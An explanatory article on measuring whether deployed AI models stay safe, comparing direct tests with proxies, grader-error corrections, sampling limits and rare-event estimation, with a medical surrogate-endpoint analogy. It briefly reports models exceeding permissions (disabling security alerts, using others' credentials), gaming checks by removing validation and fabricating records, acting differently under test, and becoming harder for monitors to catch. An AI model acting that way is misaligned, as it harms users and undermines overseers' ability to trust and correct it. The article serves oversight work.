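# Proxy measures and direct tests for monitoring the safety of deployed AI models

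## How a deployed model's safety can wear, and two ways of checking it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, go through safety tests before release. Their behaviour can still change afterwards, so the companies that run them keep monitoring them. They can measure unsafe behaviour directly, or track a signal that is easier to measure and usually changes with it.

Suppose a company runs a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands for customers. Before launch, its staff read a large sample of trial sessions and found 12 unauthorised actions per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one reply or action by the model. The company decided to accept a rate of up to 20. Six months later, the model's vendor has updated it twice, the company has rewritten the agent's instructions and connected it to new tools, and the customers differ considerably from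 the people in the trial. The company now needs to check whether the rate is still 12, or at least still under 20.

The rate of unauthorised actions is a safety property, meaning a stated fact about how a deployed model behaves. Wear is the gradual loss of a safety property after release, from any cause. The company could check for wear by repeating its original exercise, which was a direct test. In a direct test, evaluators measure the behaviour itself on inputs representative of real use and judge the outcome by the most trusted method available, which here was careful human reading. The company could instead watch a proxy, a signal that is easier to collect and is expected to move with the safety property, such as the number of alerts an automatic filter raises each day. A proxy is useful only while the two keep moving together.

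### Degrees of directness

In practice, most measurements fall somewhere between a direct test and a pure proxy. The further a measurement is from a direct test, the more it lacks of what the direct test had.

1. At the top, qualified people judge what the model did in production traffic, the real conversations and tasks it handles. Even expert verdicts are inexact. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the clinicians who rated responses to people in serious mental distress agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.
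2. A grader labels the traffic. A grader is any person or model that marks an output as a violation or not. On this rung it is usually a model, which gets through far more conversations than a clinician could and adds its own mistakes to the count.
3. The operator replays old conversations, so that a new model picks up a recorded exchange partway and continues it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, set out a version of this in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The context is real but the continuation is not. For agents, a second model has to make up the tools' responses.
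4. The operator runs a fixed test set. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, developers generally fill such sets with prompts they have picked for being difficult, severe or adversarial. A failure rate on prompts like these is not a failure rate in use.
5. An activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numerical states, flags a condition such as a harmful request. It registers something that tends to go with a violation, and no outcome at all.
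6. Usage statistics, such as complaints, refusal counts and session lengths, cost almost nothing. A change in any of them has many possible causes besides safety.

Whether a measurement counts as direct depends partly on what it is compared with. A replay is a proxy for graded traffic, but it is fairly direct compared with a probe. Working systems tend to combine more and less direct measurements. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes the monitoring that OpenAI outlined in October 2026, in which activation probes send what they flag to a reviewing model, and that model sends what it flags to an investigating agent. The reviewing model also receives a random 5% of the activity that the probes let through, to check what they miss.

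### Routes of wear

Older medical machine-learning models generally get worse over time, because each learned one task from one population of patients, and populations change. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that the same cannot be assumed of general language models. These models were not trained for a particular hospital's patients, so a change in those patients need not make them worse. They expect a language model's behaviour to vary with prompting, new knowledge and setting, in ways that are hard to predict. If they are right, an operator cannot plan around a standard pattern of decline and has to examine each cause separately.

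Updates to the model are the most obvious cause. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, alters the same weights that carry the safety training, so a change meant to improve tone or coding skill may also change what the model refuses. OpenAI's automated scores for two successive versions of GPT-5 give some idea of how far a safety property can move between models with the same name. The share of responses that met OpenAI's standard rose from 27% to 92% on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, and from 77% to 91% on a similar set about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI intended this update to improve these scores, but institutions do not always know when a vendor has updated a model's weights, as Kellogg and colleagues point out.

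An operator can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it, by editing the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) or by connecting new tools. An agent can apply an instruction more broadly than its writer meant. OpenAI disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. An agent without email access cannot send an unauthorised email, so its rate of unauthorised emails at launch cannot be used to predict how it will behave once a new tool gives it an email account.

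A change in traffic can raise the rate even if the model stays the same, because the rate is an average over everything people use the model for. Suppose the coding agent takes 5 unauthorised actions per 100,000 turns in short sessions and 75 in long ones. If a tenth of all turns are in long sessions, the overall rate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 75 = 12. If customers start trusting the agent with longer jobs and that share grows to three tenths, the rate rises to 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 75 = 26, which is well over the limit.

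Some of the change in traffic is deliberate. People who want what a model refuses to give try different wordings until one works, then share it. *Lattice* (2026) argues that fixed guardrails, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, cannot adapt to attacks or kinds of conversation that emerge after deployment. This point supports the paper's case for its own self-updating alternative, but the logic seems sound.

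### Long conversations

The difference between short and long sessions in the coding example also occurs in real systems. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, it may offer an answer that goes against its safeguards.

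OpenAI has since reported progress. In October 2025, it said its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long single conversations had improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These figures don't establish a trend. A rate above 95% cannot rise by half, so the May scenarios were presumably harder, or the 50% refers to something other than the plain rate, and OpenAI published no starting level. It had also warned in October that later measurements might not be comparable because its definitions and tools keep changing. The direction is encouraging, but both results come from internal tests on hard cases, and neither measures how often safeguards fail in ordinary long conversations.

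Outside researchers have found steep declines in the safety of other models. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open-weight models in conversations with a simulated user, a second copy of the same model instructed to keep pursuing a harmful request. A safety classifier labelled every reply. Depending on the model and the request, 85–100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38–61% of sixth replies and 15–44% of fifty-first replies. For the shorter conversations, they generated every branch of a tree with 2,048 paths and repeated this ten times, so the early fall is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. The simulated user's messages generally became milder over the conversation, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. That suggests the accumulated history matters more than the latest message, although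 a mild message can still pursue a harmful aim.

An ordinary operator would probably see better results than these. The experiment used only two requests and a user who never gave up. It also kept counting after the first unsafe reply, so the later figures partly reflect conversations that already contained one. No human checked the classifier, and its accuracy may change as conversations get longer.

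Still, very long conversations do happen. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, examined more than a million words of one user's exchanges with ChatGPT, in which it encouraged his belief for nearly a month that the fate of the world depended on him. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in that transcript, so running them would have been an easy way to detect the problem.

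Agents have a similar weakness. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described pausing internal use of a model for long autonomous tasks after it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember instructions helped.

If a conversation goes bad over fifty replies, the next user still starts afresh with the same weights, so this counts as wear only when conversations in general get longer. If the launch test used only short exchanges, the baseline failure rate was too low, and an operator could later mistake that error for wear.

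### Sudden breaks and worn instruments

Traffic usually drifts over months. A new set of weights, a new tool permission or a widely shared jailbreak (a wording that gets past the safeguards) can change the rate in a day, and such a change is better called a break. Breaks are easier to detect than drift. If the coding agent's rate jumps from 12 to 60, a single test of 100,000 turns will show it. If the rate rises by one a month, the change is hard to detect with the same test, because chance alone typically moves a count of 12 by three or four in either direction. The company would pass its limit of 20 in the ninth month without any month standing out from the one before.

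Both patterns can occur within one conversation. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports that models' internal states drifted steadily away from those associated with refusal, and shifted abruptly when the dialogue gave the model a role to play.

A measurement can also change, or fail to change, because the tool that produces it has become less reliable. Suppose an agent commits 12 violations per 100,000 turns at launch, and a monitor catches three quarters of them, raising 9 alerts. If the violation rate doubles to 24 over six months while the share the monitor catches halves, the monitor still raises 9 alerts. From the alerts alone, the operator cannot distinguish this from six months in which nothing changed.

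A monitor can become less reliable without being altered, because the model it watches changes. For example, a probe built on one version's internal states may give wrong readings on the next. The model can also become harder to monitor by any method. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves it out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers anticipated.

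Long sessions may make the grader less reliable, as well as the deployed model. Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense* cites research from the developer Anthropic in which frontier models missed subtly dangerous actions up to 30 times more often when the actions came late in a long interaction. A grader with that weakness would miss violations in long sessions, where they seem most likely.

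### Why operators ration direct tests

These are reasons to repeat the direct test often, but the first obstacle is that the relevant messages are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thinking and 0.01% contain signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 100,000 messages would include around 50 with signs of suicidal thinking and 10 with signs of psychosis or mania, and the model's responses would still have to be assessed. A filter can pick out likely cases, but it can also flag many false ones. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where a test that is right 99% of the time would flag about a hundred healthy people for each sick one.

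Trusted labels also take a lot of expert time. For that work, psychiatrists and psychologists from a group of over 170 clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses. To find 1,800 messages with signs of suicidal thinking by reading traffic at random, they would have needed to read about 3.6 million messages. Labs usually cannot share real conversations with outside researchers for privacy reasons, as OpenAI acknowledges, so the most informative evidence is often available only to the company that built the model. Some failures are also too harmful to provoke or wait for in order to count them.

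OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, starts from a related limit. Nobody can put a model into every situation it might meet, OpenAI writes, so measuring alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as its developers intend, relies on proxies. OpenAI counts even observation of real use as a proxy, because past traffic covers only the situations that have already come up.

Two of OpenAI's three ways of measuring alignment are static evaluations and observation of training and production. Static evaluations are fixed sets of tasks that track known failures, such as bypassing restrictions or misleading users, from one model to the next. They cover only what somebody thought to include, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Observation covers a wider range of tasks, but it depends on what users happen to ask and what the monitors can detect. When a safeguard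 blocks an action, observers also can't see what the model would have done next.

OpenAI gives auditor agents a large computing budget to search for misbehaviour that is too rare or too serious to wait for. An auditor alters a task or its surroundings, observes how the model responds and adapts its next attempt. Auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI turns validated findings into new static evaluations where the old ones had a gap. But because an auditor searches for bad cases, its results show that a failure can happen but not how often, so the company with the coding agent would still not know whether its figure was 12 or 26.

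## Defining the property and building the direct test

To find out whether its rate is 12 or 26, the company has to repeat its direct test, and it can compare the two results only if both tests counted the same thing in the same way. "Unauthorised actions per 100,000 turns" is ambiguous enough that two teams could read the same logs and report different rates without either making a mistake. A written specification removes most of this ambiguity.

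### A specification in five parts

1. The behaviour. The company might define an unauthorised action as any command, file edit or outside request that neither the user nor the system prompt permits. It then has to rule on awkward cases, such as an attempt that a sandbox blocks. Blocked attempts should count, because otherwise a stricter sandbox would lower the rate while the model kept trying the same things. Different behaviours need separate definitions. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tracked 19 named categories, including misrepresenting completed work and concealing uncertainty.
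2. The population of inputs. Here it is every turn in customers' sessions during the last full month, including long sessions and excluding the staff's own trials. The company draws whole sessions at random from that list and records how long each one was. It can then calculate the rate twice. The current mix of sessions gives the rate customers actually face, and the launch mix shows whether the model has changed or only its use has.
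3. The unit of counting. The company counts turns, as does *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which also gives rates per 100,000. If sessions average 50 turns, 12 violations per 100,000 turns could also mean 12 bad sessions in 2,000, or 0.6%. Both figures describe the same agent, but 0.6% sounds far worse than 0.012%, and nobody should switch between them halfway through.
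4. The limit that triggers action. The company has chosen 20 per 100,000. It should also write down what it will do if the rate passes 20, such as withdrawing the latest update or a tool permission, and how sure it needs to be first. If staff settle this after seeing the result, they will be tempted to choose a rule that the result happens to satisfy.
5. The procedure that settles whether a violation occurred. Two engineers read each session and its full tool log without knowing which model version produced it, and a third resolves disagreements.

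A second reader is worth having because a single reader would probably undercount defects. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people independently labeled 80 conversations with a food-ordering agent. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9. They disagreed on eight, and in seven of those one reader had missed a defect.

The procedure should also state what evidence the readers see. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the models' private reasoning from their grader, the error in their estimates of concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Without that reasoning, it's hard to tell whether a model had doubts it didn't disclose.

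At a minute per turn, one person would need almost 1,700 hours to read 100,000 turns, and the second reader doubles the total. Most operators will therefore want a model to do much of the grading, so they need to know how often its grades are wrong.

### Correcting for grader error

A grader can miss a real violation or flag something harmless. Its sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it correctly passes. The rate it reports, called the apparent rate, mixes real catches with false alarms:

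apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to model graders, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation. An operator estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that people have labelled.

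Suppose a grader flags 1.0% of outputs, with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.995. The true rate is then (0.010 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.005 / 0.795, or about 0.63%. If the specificity is 0.99 instead, the estimate is zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag. With perfect specificity, the true rate would be 1.25%.

So a difference of half a percentage point in specificity can decide whether there seems to be a problem, and measuring specificity that finely takes a lot of labelling. In 1,000 harmless outputs, a grader with specificity 0.995 would raise about 5 false alarms and one with 0.99 about 10, a difference that chance can easily hide.

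The coding agent's violations are much rarer than 1%, at 12 per 100,000 turns. Over that many turns, the grader with specificity 0.995 would catch about 10 real violations and raise about 500 false alarms. If the true rate rose to 26 per 100,000, total flags would rise from about 510 to about 521, but chance alone typically moves a total of that size by more than 20, so the company would not notice the increase. The grader would need a specificity of about 0.9999 to bring false alarms down to the number of real catches.

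An easier remedy is to have people read everything the grader flags. At a minute each, 510 turns take about one day's work, and this review removes nearly all the false alarms. It doesn't find the violations the grader missed, but the company can estimate how many there are from a labelled sample. However, the grader's sensitivity is hard to estimate precisely when violations are scarce. If a grader catches 10 of 12 known violations, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 95%.

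*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides a real example of the correction reaching its floor of zero, though in scientific peer review, not safety. Its classifier, which looked for similar pairs of review items, caught 61 of 70 true matches (sensitivity 0.871) and correctly rejected 91 of 94 non-matches (specificity 0.968). The researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the apparent rate fell below 3.2%. That may be acceptable when matches are common, but a safety team using this classifier would report zero for almost any property it cared about.

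The formula also becomes unreliable when the grader can barely tell violations from harmless outputs, because the denominator is then small. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the uncertainty can grow sharply in this case. It also notes that an operator can reuse one calibration across several models only if the grader makes the same errors on all of them. Operators therefore need to recheck the grader after updating a deployed model, since the new version may write differently.

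Correcting the measured rate doesn't help when a grader flags nothing, because with an apparent rate of zero the formula returns zero or less whatever the true rate is. In a batch of 100 simulated conversations, the automatic pass/fail check that Zhang and colleagues studied flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the grading model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but its scoring form had no category for most of them, and the pass/fail check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. Many of the defects were unrelated to safety, but the same fault could hide a safety violation. An operator should therefore plant some known violations and confirm that they reach the final count.

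### How well model graders agree with people

Most recent studies report how often a grader agrees with human labels, usually along with Cohen's kappa. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This correction matters when violations are rare. If 99% of outputs are safe, a grader that calls everything safe agrees with an expert 99% of the time, but its kappa and sensitivity are both zero.

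Model graders agree fairly well with people on whether a model complied with an openly harmful request. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared a Claude grader with one human annotator on 185 responses and found a kappa of 0.86 for unsafe compliance. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), model graders and people labelled 80 examples, with a kappa of 0.74 for final answers and 0.71 for the reasoning before them. The graders agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with one another. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) compared the majority vote of five graders with that of three annotators on 500 samples. The two votes matched on harmfulness 89.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. Most disagreements involved borderline severity or cultural context, and the study attributed only 13% of them to clear grader error.

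The results are weaker where the judgement needs expertise. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a grader with two domain experts on whether counselling responses were harmful. Raw agreement was 78–87%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33–0.39. Unreliable expert labels may partly explain the low kappa, since the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's mental-health responses for OpenAI disagreed with one another fairly often. Even so, an operator of a counselling product shouldn't rely on a grader validated only on requests for bomb-making instructions.

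Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found a similar divide without using expert labels. They gave six graders the same responses in six languages and checked whether the verdicts changed. A grader that changes its verdict when a response is translated must be wrong at least once, although a consistent grader can also be wrong. The graders were more consistent on violence and crime than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. One grader, Command-A, gave matching safety labels for the advice 98.7% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09 because it called nearly everything safe.

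Deliberate attacks are even harder to grade. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked several safety graders against more than 6,000 human labels and found that accuracy often fell close to chance when the attacks, the models or the subjects changed. The sample contained only outputs that another grader had flagged, so it left out the easy refusals and probably makes graders look worse than they would on ordinary traffic. But production traffic also includes jailbreaks, and a grader's average score may hide poor performance on them.

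An operator needs sensitivity and specificity more than kappa, but few studies report them directly. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, reports the full comparison for 500 responses. The grader flagged 183 of the 186 responses that people called unsafe, a sensitivity of 98%. It also flagged 43 of the 314 that people called safe, a specificity of only 86%. *SARSteer* treats these false alarms as reassuring, since they mean the grader overstates the risk. That's reasonable for comparing defences on a set full of harmful requests. But in traffic where 1% of outputs are unsafe, only about one flag in 15 would be correct at these error rates. Specificity would probably be higher on ordinary conversations, which look less suspicious, but the operator would have to measure it there.

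### How many turns to test

Even with a perfect grader, a small sample can miss a rare behaviour. If each turn independently has a probability p of being a violation, the chance of seeing none in n turns is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. An operator who sees no violations in n turns can therefore be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

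| Rate to rule out | Turns needed, with no violations | Reading time at one minute per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 500,000 hours |

A full-time reader works about 2,000 hours a year, so the last row would take one person 250 years. A single violation raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n. Sheahan and Carroll used the same arithmetic to describe what their sample could detect. Grading responses in about 100,000 conversations gave them a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of any behaviour with a true rate of 0.003%.

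The rule of three also applies to graders. To show that a grader wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless outputs, an operator needs to run it on about 30,000 outputs known to be harmless and get no false alarms.

The company expects some violations from the coding agent, so it makes little sense to wait for a clean sample. A run of 15,000 turns with no violations would put the upper limit at 20 per 100,000, but an agent with a true rate of 12 per 100,000 would produce such a run only about one time in six. The company would do better to test more turns and set thresholds for the count. In 100,000 turns, 12 or fewer violations would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 20 per 100,000, and 29 or more would show that it is above. A count from 13 to 28 would be inconclusive. The launch result of 12 only just passed. With 400,000 turns, the inconclusive range narrows to roughly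 16 to 24 per 100,000.

These figures are valid only if violations are independent, and an agent's violations often aren't. If it misreads its permissions early in a session, it may repeat the same forbidden action many times. If the 12 violations came from only four sessions, the evidence is closer to four independent events than to twelve, and the true rate is much less certain. The company should therefore sample whole sessions and calculate its margin of error from the differences between them.

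### Estimating rates too low to count

Random sampling is impractical for some of the most serious behaviours, such as giving useful help with a weapon, where an operator might want a limit of 1 in 10 million or lower. Operators can instead focus on conversations where violations are likely. OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to identify valuable data for safety evaluation. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's content, and a logistic classifier can turn those numbers into a probability, such as the chance that a conversation contains a violation. The classifier uses little enough compute to run on far more conversations than a reasoning model could process.

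Targeted sampling of this kind finds more violations per hour of reading, but the share of violations in the selected conversations is not the rate in traffic. To estimate that rate, an operator must know how likely each conversation was to be selected, and must also sample some of those the classifier passed over. Most of the uncertainty can come from this second group. Suppose the company reads the 10,000 most suspicious turns out of a million and finds 90 violations, then reads 10,000 of the rest and finds none. By the rule of three, the unread turns could still contain almost 300 more. The true rate could be anywhere from 9 to about 39 per 100,000, a range that includes the limit.

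Another option is to estimate the probability of a violation on each query, even when an ordinary test finds none. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once.

#### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to predict failures in deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. They had a model write many queries asking for instructions for making one of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, and estimated each query's chance of producing a harmful output. They then fitted a trend to the ten highest probabilities and extended it to predict the highest probability in a larger set of queries.

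The trend comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If p is the probability that the most dangerous of n queries produces a harmful output, −ln(p) should shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose this probability is one in a million for the worst of 100 queries and one in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000. Then −ln(p) falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Multiplying by two thirds twice more gives 4.1, so the worst of 100,000 queries should produce a harmful output about 1.7% of the time.

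Jones and colleagues ran tests that used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000. In these tests, 86% of misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for the most dangerous query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% of forecasts were too low. That accuracy is good for a forecast about 100 times as many queries, but it isn't enough to distinguish 12 from 26.

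The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. This assumption fails when attackers adapt or customers find new uses, which are two of the main reasons a safety property weakens over time. The method also extrapolates from only ten data points, assuming the trend continues. To save computation, most of the experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which misses every other way of giving the same help. A smaller experiment with repeated sampling came closer to measuring the real behaviour, but it still checked for a keyword. If a trusted judge reads the sampled outputs and the queries come from real traffic, the measured part of the curve can be a direct test, though any value beyond the largest sample is still a forecast.

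#### Importance sampling

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of a harmful answer to a given query without waiting for the deployed model to produce one. The researchers first weaken the model's internal signal associated with refusal, which creates a less safe version that often gives harmful answers. They sample answers from this version and use a grader to identify the harmful ones. They then weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing that text divided by the unsafe version's probability of writing it. The sum of these weights, divided by the total number of sampled answers, is the estimated probability that the original model gives a harmful answer.

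Suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully in 400 of 1,000 samples, and each harmful answer is 4,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 400 × (1/4,000) / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands of answers to measure a rate that low with any confidence.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) had already used importance sampling, an old technique, for single-token outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Angell and colleagues extended it to whole answers and tested it on five open-weight models with 313 harmful queries. Their estimates generally matched brute-force results from 10,000 samples per query while using 10–20 times fewer samples. Over those 10,000 attempts, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully at least once to 74% of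 the queries, compared with 1.6% when it gave only its most predictable answer.

The estimate is unbiased as long as the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer the original can. In practice, the two versions also have to be fairly similar, or a few answers with enormous weights will dominate the result. The researchers therefore blended the unsafe version with the original, or switched to the original partway through an answer, and searched for the settings that gave the steadiest estimates.

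Grader errors can distort the estimate more here than in ordinary sampling. In the example above, the original model almost always refuses and the unsafe version refuses 60% of the time, so a typical refusal has a weight of about 1.7. If the grader mistakes a single refusal for a harmful answer, the estimate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 18 in 10,000. An operator should have people check every flagged answer with a large weight.

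Importance sampling also needs access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. A larger limitation is that it doesn't measure how often customers send a given query or its more dangerous variants. Rewording a query without any adversarial intent could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, one rewording of a question about spreading xenophobia raised it from about one in a million to 19%. Importance sampling can come close to a direct test of how a model responds to a fixed query, but the operator still needs a representative sample of inputs to estimate how often harm occurs in use.

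#### Interpolating with a less safe model

Logit path extrapolation, introduced in 2026, also uses a less safe variant but measures a series of models between that variant and the original. Before choosing each word or part of a word, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. The method generates answers from a weighted average of the two models' scores. A weight of 0 reproduces the less safe variant, and a weight of 1 reproduces the original.

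The operator starts near the original model and moves towards the unsafe variant in steps of 0.05, sampling ten answers at each step, until at least half comply with the harmful request. The operator then works back towards the original, sampling up to 100 answers per step, and stops when none comply. The logarithm of the compliance rate tends to fall in a straight line over this range, so the operator extends the line to a weight of 1, which is the original model. If compliance is 10% at a weight of 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, the estimate for the original is 1 in 100,000.

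Its developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, with prompts from a set of 200 harmful requests. They kept the prompts that had produced no compliant answers in 100 attempts and tried to predict which would produce at least one in 100,000 attempts. The method predicted this as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers, and better than importance sampling. However, their version of importance sampling drew directly from the unsafe variant, without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues used, so the comparison doesn't settle which method is better. The test also measured how well the method ranked prompts by risk. The method could rank prompts well and still get their rates wrong by a constant factor, which would matter to anyone comparing the rates with a limit.

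The straight line is an observed pattern that isn't guaranteed to hold, and it could fail without warning if the two models misbehave in different ways. Suppose an unsafe coding agent mostly deletes files, while the deployed agent's rare violations mostly involve borrowed credentials. The line would follow the rate of deletions down to almost zero and miss the credential violations. Every answer the operator grades also comes from a blended model that no customer uses, so the result is further from a direct test than an importance-sampling estimate, which reweights each answer to match the deployed model's probabilities.

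## When a proxy can stand in for the direct test

The company can't repeat such a long direct test after every update, so it needs to know when a proxy would lead it to the same decision. Medical researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades, because the outcomes that matter most to patients, such as death or loss of sight, can take years to appear.

Clinical researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead of waiting for patient outcomes. A surrogate endpoint is a laboratory result or physical sign that they expect to predict those outcomes. Blood pressure, cholesterol and tumour shrinkage are common examples. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, reviewed surrogates across several diseases and found many cases in which a treatment improved the surrogate without helping patients, and some in which it shortened their lives.

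### The CAST trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These extra beats are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death, so doctors expected that suppressing them would save lives. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed them well. US regulators approved the drugs for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias, although no trial had shown that they reduced deaths. Eventually, more than 200,000 Americans took them each year.

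The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then counted deaths. It enrolled people who had survived a heart attack and still had frequent extra heartbeats. Investigators first tried the drugs on these patients, kept those whose extra beats a drug suppressed, and randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. The surrogate, extra beats, had therefore already improved in every patient in the comparison.

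In April 1989, the trial's safety board found 56 deaths among patients taking encainide or flecainide and 22 among those taking a placebo, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to the final count summarised in the medical newsletter Journal Watch. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Moricizine was later found to raise the risk of death too.

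Other easily measured signals would not have helped, because fainting, heart failure and several other non-lethal problems were about equally common in both groups. The investigators could not explain the extra deaths.

CAST is strong evidence about these drugs in these patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors have since applied the result to heart conditions that the trial never studied. Similarly, evidence that a proxy works or fails in one setting doesn't prove that it will do the same everywhere.

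### Why correlation is not enough

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the arrhythmia drugs to illustrate the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate generally goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would have to do to replace the true outcome in a trial. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, recount, Prentice wanted a test for "no treatment effect" on the surrogate to be a valid test for "no treatment effect" on the true outcome too. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, write the criteria for checking this with Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome:

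1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the true outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. For patients with the same surrogate reading, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S), where f is a probability distribution.

For the coding agent, Z is the version of the model, S is the rate of alerts and T is the rate of unauthorised actions. The equation then requires that a given alert rate correspond to the same rate of unauthorised actions in the old and new versions. A correlation between alerts and unauthorised actions doesn't establish this.

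Suppose that on the old version every customer's violation rate is twice their alert rate, so a customer with 6 alerts per 100,000 turns has 12 violations. The new version makes fewer obvious mistakes and more of the kind the filter misses, so every customer's violation rate is now four times their alert rate. Alerts and violations are perfectly correlated across customers within each version, but if a customer's alerts fall from 6 to 5 with the new version, their violations rise from 12 to 20.

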